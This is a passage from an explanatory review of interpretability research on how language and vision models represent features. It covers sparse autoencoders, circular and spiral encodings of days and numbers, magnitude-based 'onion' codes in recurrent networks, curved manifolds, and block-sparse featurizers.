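The differences between runs are more troubling. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 atoms on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only about 30% of the atoms matched. Features could still be directions, since training may stop at different imperfect solutions. But the result undermines the idea that an autoencoder's atoms are the network's own list of features. If several lists reconstruct the activations about equally well, good reconstruction isn't enough to identify the right one.

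Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in practical comparisons. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. Writing an instruction in the prompt worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better on an autoencoder's atoms than on the original activations. They chose conditions that should have favoured the autoencoders, such as few training examples or mislabelled ones, but found no consistent advantage.

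The detection results count against sparse autoencoders but in favour of directions, because a difference between two averages and a standard linear probe are both directions. Both methods have the advantage of labelled examples, which autoencoders don't use, so the comparison is less relevant to finding features that nobody has thought of. The success of prompting shows that adding a direction isn't the most effective way to control a model, but it isn't evidence about how the model encodes features.

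The reconstruction error is the hardest of these problems to interpret. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Part of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. For a single feature of strength a, the autoencoder chooses the reading f that minimizes (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, so every reading is slightly too low. Another part may come from directions too rare for the autoencoder to learn. The rest could come from features that aren't directions, but how much of the error comes from each source cannot be determined from its size. Even a tiny error would not rule out such features, because an autoencoder can approximate a curve with many atoms, each covering a short stretch.

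## 2024 to 2026: features that no single direction describes

From 2024, researchers described specific features that no single direction can represent. Some need several dimensions, but always the same ones, as a position on a map needs two coordinates. Language models represent the days of the week this way. Other features have no fixed set of dimensions that isolates them. The clearest case comes from small networks that store a sequence of symbols by magnitude.

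### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Both models also represent the months this way, and GPT-2 does so for the years of the 20th century.

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at (1, 0):

| Day | Position | Reading along Monday's direction |
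|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along Monday's direction, so that direction doesn't distinguish them. No single direction puts the seven days in calendar order, because the readings along any direction rise over one half of the circle and fall over the other.

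There is also no fixed vector for "one day later", as there roughly was for "king" and "queen". The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the vector from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and still closest to Thursday. What works for every day is a rotation by a seventh of a turn:

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y).

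A pattern in two dimensions may be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude for independent parts, and dog breeds for parts that don't occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. The coordinates of a point on the circle depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if the first is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78.

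Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. One score is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a straight line. For seven points evenly spaced on a circle, this share is 2/7, since no line passes through more than two of them. A feature looks irreducible if the first score is high and the second is low. Among 1,000 candidates from GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers could not interpret most of the other high-ranking candidates, and did not know whether irreducible features are rare or their method missed them.

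They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 correct | 143 correct |
| Mistral 7B | 31 correct | 125 correct |
| GPT-2 | 8 correct | 10 correct |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so having the circles isn't enough to do it. In the other two models, the researchers moved the activation vector at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle.

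### Numbers on a spiral

A number has a size, which fits on a line, but also a last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent both. They describe the activation vector for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with the strengths

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

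With a single period T, this is a spiral like a coiled spring. As the number increases, its position moves steadily along a line and goes round a circle once every T steps. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same angle but at different points along the line. All four periods together give one line and four circles, which fit in a fixed nine-dimensional subspace.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For 36 + 28, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 0.6 of a turn and 28 at 0.8. The sum is 1.4 turns, which is the same position as 0.4, so the answer ends in 4. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.28 of a turn add up to 0.64, which gives the answer 64. The other circles help to make the answer sharper. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. It requires a nonlinear step, because

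cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and no weighted sum can multiply two activations together. A rotation by a fixed amount, such as "one day later", needs only a fixed matrix, but here one number determines how far to rotate the other.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation vector for the first number in a sum with the formula's vector for a different number. This raised the model's score for the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation vector for that number. A fit with the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a fit with powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success.

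On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the spiral did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. The representations of numbers therefore seem to have structure that the formula leaves out.

### How models use these shapes

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August half a turn, although a model with circles for months could get the answer that way.

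They showed this by copying part of the activation vector from a question about months into an unrelated sum such as "3 + 5 =". The model then gave the sum from the month question, in this case 14, or sometimes 114. It did so in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. The method also explained some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", it had often calculated the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it to the right month.

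About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18 (28 neurons) do most of the addition for numbers, months, days and hours. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. These neurons fall into groups that work on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers but not a 12-month year. The circle of months appears at the last word of the question only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

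This is compatible with the earlier interventions. The model gets the starting month from the circle at the word "August", so changing the circle changes the answer. But for this model, Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks seems too strong. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may still rotate the circle.

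Another open question was whether the points on the circle between two days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the experiment with 22 clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

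They also gave the model texts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation vector halfway to the next day on the circle. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a "late minus early" direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore seems to have its own direction.

Gupta and colleagues then steered the model around the whole circle from an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, much like the stable regions Janiak and colleagues had found. For texts split between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation vectors stayed close to the angle of one day and moved towards the centre of the circle, instead of landing halfway between the two days.

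These results suggest that the weekday feature is seven separate states arranged in a circle, which makes it less of a problem for the directions view. Each day has its own direction, and the length of the vector reflects how certain the day is. The directions overlap, but a threshold can remove the interference. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1 and r is the projection onto Monday's direction, ReLU(r − 0.63) is positive only for Monday. The arrangement resembles the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, but with seven corners. A list of seven directions still leaves out that the days are in calendar order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* traces such arrangements to correlations in the training data.

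Days may be a special case because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues note that continuous features, such as colour, could behave differently. Part of the step pattern comes from the words for the days in the model's vocabulary, but some remained when they removed these words from the measurement.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature that, unlike circles and spirals, does not stay within a few fixed dimensions. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates the same activation vector after each one. The network in the study had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order, so one activation vector had to hold the whole sequence by the end of the reading phase.

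The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own dimensions. To test this, they searched for a rotation of activation space that would separate the positions. If it exists, one can copy the dimensions for the second position from one sequence to another, and the network will repeat the second sequence with only its second symbol changed. They also tested whether dimensions might belong to pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both methods worked for large networks and failed for small ones:

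| Numbers in the activation vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence correctly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit by pair of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row shows the method that worked for the small networks. In these networks, a symbol has about the same direction at every position, and its magnitude encodes that position. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each symbol has 0.4 times the magnitude of the one before.

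For example, let the symbol A have the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A gives

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4).

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the strongest symbol, A, and subtracts it at full strength, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). B is now strongest, and subtracting it at strength 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), so the last symbol is A. The factor has to be below 0.5, because otherwise the later symbols could together outweigh the first one. This is called an onion representation because the network can read each layer only after removing the one above it.

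No direction in this example stands for "A in third place". The reading along (1, 0) is 1.16, which combines the first and third symbols. Copying that dimension from another sequence would change every A at once. But the representation is still a sum of the symbols' vectors, and one can edit a symbol by adding a vector. Adding 0.4 × (1, −1) replaces the B with an A and gives (1.56, 0), which the network would repeat as A, A, A. The assumption that a direction keeps its meaning at every strength fails, because (1, 0) means "A comes first" at strength 1 and "A comes second" at strength 0.4.

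The edits in the table's last row work this way. Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new symbol and the old one. They also tried to read the whole sequence from the activation vector. For networks whose activation vector had 64 numbers, linear probes succeeded 1% of the time and small nonlinear networks 4%. A probe that removed one symbol at a time succeeded 97% of the time.

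The evidence that the small networks store positions by magnitude consists of the successful edits, the failure of the linear methods, and the way the networks process the sequence. The edits alone would not prove it, because they also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, which have separate dimensions for each position. As the small networks read a sequence, they gradually let in less of each new symbol across the whole activation vector, whereas the largest networks close off particular dimensions at particular positions.

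The onion representation results from feedback as well as small size. During the repeat phase, each network receives its previous output as input, which identifies the symbol to subtract next. When the researchers removed this feedback, networks with 64 numbers learned a linear code, and editing by pairs of symbols worked 95% of the time. An onion representation therefore suits a task in which the network retrieves stored items one by one in a known order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it can't serve as a general memory.

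They suspect, but did not test, that large language models could develop something similar, since these models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions. Normalization in transformers would not rule this out, because it removes the length of the vector (1.16, 0.4) but keeps the ratio between its two entries.

So far there is no comparable case in a large model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that uses a variable it represents nonlinearly. Among the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collected in 2026, the only magnitude code is the one in these recurrent networks. For large language models, they list mostly circles and spirals, including a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

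### Whether a circle counts as linear

Engels and colleagues first called their paper "Not all language model features are linear", but changed the title and added a footnote after other researchers objected. They now agree that the circles are linear in that each lies in a fixed low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that one dimension isn't enough to describe it.

This defence of linear methods is good because, if the plane is fixed, two projections recover a point's position on the circle exactly, and Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to find the circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accordingly describes their circles as linear features with several dimensions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the same circles, along with the number spiral, as strong evidence that some concepts are encoded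 nonlinearly. The two papers use the word "linear" differently but don't disagree about what the models do.

Olah's two requirements, that features add and that a longer vector means a stronger feature, give a more useful way to distinguish linear from nonlinear representations. The weekday circle seems to meet the second requirement, since uncertainty about the day shortens the vector without changing its direction. Onion representations don't, because changing the vector's length changes which position the symbol is assigned to. By this definition, the circle is a two-dimensional linear feature, while onion representations are nonlinear.

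Features that are linear only under the looser definition are harder to monitor and edit. Monitoring a circle requires two weighted sums instead of one, and the vector that changes Monday to Tuesday does not change Thursday to Friday. The definition also needs a limit on the number of dimensions, because the whole activation space is a linear subspace, and without a limit every feature would count as linear.

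### Making the claim testable

These cases matter most for the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions. The weak form holds only that some are, a distinction Lee and colleagues credit to Lewis Smith in 2024. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. The onion representation is a counterexample for neural networks in general, and the circles are a counterexample for language models if a direction must be one-dimensional.

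The weak form does not specify which features it covers, so no counterexample can refute it. Supporting examples also provide little evidence about other cases. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" in pairs such as "king" and "queen" may not be the same feature as gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. A result for one language model may also not hold for its successor.

They therefore give a formal definition for testing one feature at a time, in one layer of one model and on one set of inputs. The feature has to come with a target value y for every input x, a way to measure errors, and a largest acceptable error ε. The claim that a linear representation has formed is then that some matrix W and vector b satisfy

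average error between W·h(x) + b and y(x) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer. The claim that the model uses this representation is separate. To support it, researchers have to specify a change to h(x) and show that the output changes as the feature would require.

Applied to the circle of days, the definition gives different answers for different features:

- "Weekend" is linear. The direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives a reading of 0.90 for both, and at most 0.22 for any other day.
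- The number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, is not linear unless ε is large. The best weighted sum reads Monday as 3 and Sunday as 5, and explains only about two thirds of the variance.
- The pair of coordinates on the circle is linear by construction, with no error at all.

Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample, but they also allow the target to be a vector, so the circle passes their test if researchers choose its coordinates as the feature. Their definition doesn't determine which feature is right to test, but it requires researchers to state their choice, which makes it harder to redefine the feature after a failure.

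The claim that a model represents months in a circle is too vague to be true or false unless it also specifies the layer and the position in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes find the circle at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last word of the question they don't reliably find it before layer 22.

### If any nonlinear map is allowed

Researchers can use nonlinear methods to search for features that linear methods miss, such as the onion representation, but Sutter and colleagues show that nonlinear methods can also find structure that isn't there.

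They studied a common test of whether a network implements a certain algorithm. The test uses a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert an activation vector into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the coordinates for that variable from one run to the other, converts the result back into an activation vector, and lets the network finish. If the output usually matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm. When the alignment map is a rotation, this is the kind of linear test that failed on the small recurrent networks.

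Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, this test can succeed perfectly for essentially any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. They assume that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, so the map can in effect identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. They also assume that for every possible output, some activation vector at that layer produces it. After the swap, the map can therefore convert the new coordinates into an activation vector that gives the desired answer, which means that the map carries out the algorithm with little contribution from the network.

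They also showed that one can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With nonlinear maps, the test gave a perfect score even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their score during training roughly followed the model's accuracy.

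Powerful probes have the same problem, which intervention-based tests were meant to solve. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little from these tests without assuming something about how networks encode information, and most researchers have assumed that the encoding is linear.

The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and a map that amounts to a lookup table should fail on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its score was low. Testing on new cases is one way to tell a real nonlinear representation from an invented one. Another is to restrict the map, as Csordás and colleagues did by allowing only one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scales. Sutter and colleagues found no principled rule for how complex a map may be. They leaned towards the linear representation hypothesis in this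 case because linear maps followed the model's progress, but they wrote that they could not formally justify this intuition.

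## 2025 and 2026: curved features and methods that look for subspaces

The circles and spirals in language models each span several directions, which a sparse autoencoder treats as separate features. In 2026, several groups changed the formula of the linear representation hypothesis so that a term can be a point on a curve instead of a multiple of a fixed direction. They also studied how sparse autoencoders handle curved features and built methods that look for small subspaces instead of single directions.

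### Adding points on curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call their version of the formula an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. An activation vector is then

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …,

where each mᵢ is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the many possible manifolds contribute to any one vector. If a manifold is a straight ray from the origin, its points have the form aᵢdᵢ, a strength times a direction. The old formula is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

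For example, let the weekday circle lie in the first two dimensions of a layer, and let "French" have the third dimension as its direction. A French text about Tuesday, with strength 2 for French, then has the activation vector

(0.62, 0.78, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.62, 0.78, 2).

The features still add. What changes is that the weekday now counts as one feature with a position, instead of several features with strengths.

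Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks follow this model exactly. They write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because it's an open question whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. To find candidate manifolds, they gave Llama 3.1 8B texts such as "They are 40 years old", changed only the number, and plotted the activation vectors from layer 19. Years formed a spiral, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface. Ages and temperatures formed roughly straight lines, so some continuous features fit the old formula well.

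### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose activation vectors can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs each one by scaling a single atom. If the nearest atom is at an angle θ from a point, the best reconstruction misses the point by sin θ. With n atoms spaced evenly round the circle, the error is largest halfway between neighbouring atoms, where it is sin(π/n).

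| Atoms | Worst error, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|
| 8 | 38% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 32 | 10% |
| 63 | 5% |

Two perpendicular directions used together, with strengths that may be negative, reproduce every point exactly.

As the allowed error shrinks, the number of atoms needed grows faster for features with more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that, with one active atom, the number needed to cover a sphere in d dimensions with error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d−1). Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many atoms for a circle and four times as many for an ordinary sphere.

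An autoencoder that can use two atoms at a time can avoid this. Three atoms at 120 degrees to one another are then enough for the whole circle, because every point is a sum of the two atoms on either side of it, with positive strengths. But the usual training objective also penalizes the total strength of the atoms. A point halfway between two of the three atoms needs a strength of 1 from each, for a total of 2, while a single atom pointing straight at it would need only 1. An autoencoder with spare atoms can reduce its penalty by pointing one into the gap, and then others into the smaller gaps that remain. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a version of this for perpendicular atoms, and conclude that the objective rewards splitting a feature into many atoms.

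This can't be the whole explanation. Many newer autoencoders fix the number of active atoms instead of penalizing their strengths, and Bhalla and colleagues found that these break up curved features too.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. The group may have no more atoms than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which means two for a circle. The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling comes in two forms, shattering and dilution:

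| Regime | Atoms used for one circle | Active at any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two | Both |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few, each for its own stretch |
| Dilution | Many | Several that overlap |

They also prove that capture is possible if some group of atoms spans exactly the manifold's subspace, the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold accurately, and all the atoms are close enough to perpendicular. For a subspace with k dimensions, the dot product of any two atoms must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. The theorem assumes an idealized way of calculating the strengths that is more powerful than the single weighted sum and ReLU of a real autoencoder. It also assumes that the right atoms exist, but training may not produce them.

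To see what training produces, the researchers built artificial activation vectors with 128 dimensions. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Every test vector was a sum of points from four of these 48 manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

Capture worked best with about four active atoms. The autoencoders shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more. Even at the best setting, capture must have been incomplete for many inputs, because four circles together span eight dimensions, and representing each circle with a fixed pair of atoms would require eight active atoms.

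The researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the most useful atoms one by one and measured how much of the shape these could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions, as expected from dilution.

Some of the atoms were meaningful on their own. For the years, many atoms responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. It is therefore debatable whether the autoencoder had split one feature or found several.

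Tiling might also help explain why two training runs often produce different atoms, since there are many ways to cut the same circle into arcs. Bhalla and colleagues found that atoms from different autoencoders matched poorly when compared on ordinary text, but much better when compared only on the points of one manifold.

### Grouping atoms by how they activate

If an autoencoder has spread a circle over many atoms, one can try to put them back together afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They recorded only whether each atom was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fitted the probability of each pattern of atoms as

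p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum covers every pair of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often an atom is on in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other atoms. Two atoms that capture a circle have a positive coupling, and two that cover different arcs of a shattered circle have a negative one. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore a hint that two atoms belong to the same manifold, and a standard clustering algorithm can sort the atoms into groups.

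An atom's direction is a worse guide. The two atoms that capture a circle can be perpendicular, with a dot product of zero, just like two unrelated atoms. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, with three atoms each, the couplings separated the three groups much more clearly than the dot products, which failed to do so. A simpler measure, how often one atom is on when another is, did about as well as the couplings. The test covered only nine atoms, but the method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues call the whole procedure "a workaround, not a solution". Dilution makes the groups hard to find because it produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

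### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the directions before training instead. Their block-sparse featurizer has blocks of b directions where a sparse autoencoder has single atoms. For each block g it calculates a list of b numbers, zg, and it rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …,

where Dg contains the directions of block g. Only a few blocks may be active, but an active block can use all its directions freely. With b = 1, this is a kind of sparse autoencoder.

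Suppose a block with two directions has the numbers (3, 4). The length of this vector, 5, measures how strongly the feature is present, and its angle gives the feature's position, such as the day of the week. The method chooses blocks by length alone, because rotating the two directions within their plane would change the 3 and the 4 but not the 5. It also applies no ReLU to the individual numbers, because if neither could be negative, two perpendicular directions could reach only a quarter of the plane.

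Fel and colleagues tried three variants:

- The vanilla version learns separate weights for reading and writing, and keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest lengths.
- The Grassmannian version keeps blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same ones for reading and writing.
- The group lasso version shortens every block by a learned threshold and drops those that reach zero. A threshold of 1 turns (3, 4) into (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. It also penalizes the total length of the blocks.

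They first tested the method on artificial sums of 128 known manifolds, half of them straight and half curved. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of its manifold's variance, depending on the variant. A sparse autoencoder limited to as many atoms as the manifold had dimensions recovered 53%. The researchers built the method's assumption into the data, so these results show only that the method works when that assumption is true.

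On the same test, an alternative called a mixture of factor analyzers recovered only 38%, because it assigns each activation vector to one multidimensional region and can't treat a vector as a sum of several features. Black and colleagues had the same problem when they clustered polytopes. When Fel and colleagues added up contributions from several of the mixture's regions instead, recovery rose to 88%.

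### Counting bits

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of real activations, and larger blocks always reconstruct them better because they have more degrees of freedom. Fel and colleagues therefore compared how many bits it takes to transmit an activation vector with a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for the list of active blocks, the numbers inside them, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe all the directions.

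Blocks save the most bits on the first item. With 4,096 blocks of four directions, it takes about 81 bits to specify which eight blocks are active. A sparse autoencoder with the same 16,384 directions, 32 of them active, needs about 330 bits because it has to specify each active direction separately. Blocks lose some of this advantage if a feature needs only one direction, since the method still transmits four numbers for the block.

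Fel and colleagues used DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, and allowed an error of 20%, which barely affected how useful the model was for classifying images. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions in the Grassmannian version. In the vanilla version, the best block size was one to three directions, and a block size of one is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They note that the differences near the optimum were small, and trust only the general finding that some grouping helps.

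In a separate test in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave each block up to 16 directions and measured how many it used. Their measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a block varies along a single direction and 16 if it varies equally along all 16. The average levelled off between two and four. They conclude that most concepts in the vision models are multidimensional, which they find unsurprising because photographs show a three-dimensional world.

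The number of directions a block appears to use depends heavily on the measure. The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, while the effective rank gives them more. *Structuring Sparsity* reports both, and by effective rank the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 10 of their 16 directions (60% to 66%). The result doesn't show whether a block holds one feature with several dimensions or several separate features. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, it can lead a block to use spare directions for whatever often occurs alongside its main feature.

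Other tests on DINOv3 also favoured blocks, with qualifications. Single blocks detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms did, but the researchers first fitted the best direction within each block for each class, which isn't possible with a single atom. They also rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun and found one block whose length followed the brightness of the scene for all of them. But the length is a single number, so this doesn't show that brightness needs several dimensions.

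### Tests outside Goodfire

Much of this evidence comes from one group. Many of the researchers behind the capture study and the block-sparse featurizers work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* shares several authors with that work. Dalili and Mahdavi, at Pennsylvania State University, built a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder for language models that is similar to the block-sparse featurizers. It also keeps the blocks with the greatest length, and it penalizes blocks for using more dimensions than they need.

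They trained it and five conventional autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. It had the lowest absorption rate, at 0.046 compared with 0.114 for the best conventional autoencoder. Absorption is the failure in which a specific atom represents part of what a general one should. Its features were no easier to interpret, with an automated score of 0.833 against 0.840 for the best conventional autoencoder, and it explained slightly less variance. The advantage therefore seems real but limited to certain failures.

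One of its blocks, with six directions, responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had needed 35 atoms for the days, months and years. Dalili and Mahdavi interpret the block as a single feature that had been split across atoms. The block could also contain several features, because the day of the week and the year can vary independently, which makes them separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

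*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) proposes a different rule for choosing blocks and reports that it significantly reduces feature splitting. Grouping directions evidently doesn't eliminate splitting by itself. The paper also allows blocks of different sizes. Fel and colleagues had to choose a single block size before training, although their results suggest that features vary in how many dimensions they use.

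A block is still linear, so it can find the plane that contains the weekday circle but doesn't represent the circle itself. Researchers see the shape only when they plot the points. Dalili and Mahdavi list the lack of meaningful coordinates inside a block as a limitation of their method. Blocks also don't obviously help with onion representations, where a symbol's strength encodes its position. In a forum discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter objected that such methods are still approximations fitted to activations, and would prefer to read the shape from the network's weights.

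Fel and colleagues suspect that their method is a poor match for language and video, where features may be organized in time or in hierarchies. They present blocks as one hypothesis about the structure of activations, which researchers should replace where it doesn't fit.

### The curve detectors, again

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 give the clearest comparison of neurons, atoms and blocks, because researchers had already studied them for years. The ten original neurons don't cover every orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found atoms for most of the missing orientations. This supports describing features as directions, because the network responded to these orientations even though no single neuron was devoted to them.

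Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16 directions per block. One block was active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which they call the curve manifold. On this view, the neurons and the atoms each cover a short stretch of one continuous feature.

The loop is more complicated than a circle. The researchers split it into harmonics, which are circular motions at different speeds. If θ is the orientation of the curve, the harmonic with number ω follows

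(cos ωθ, sin ωθ).

The first harmonic completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360 degrees, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second completes two cycles, so it has the same position for a curve and its 180-degree rotation. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The second harmonic could also explain why some neurons respond to a curve in two opposite orientations.

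A sum of harmonics can describe any closed loop, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher ones were not noise. They fed the same block an artificial input containing only the first harmonic and random noise of matching strength. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance.

This rules out noise, but an ordinary ring of separate detectors would also produce higher harmonics. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(cos(θ − p) − 0.5), where p is its preferred orientation, so it is active only within 60 degrees of p. The first harmonic then accounts for 61% of the variance in its response, the second for 30% and the third for 8%. A ring of such neurons has the same shares, which are fairly close to the measured ones. The harmonics are therefore compatible with either ten narrow detectors or one continuous loop.

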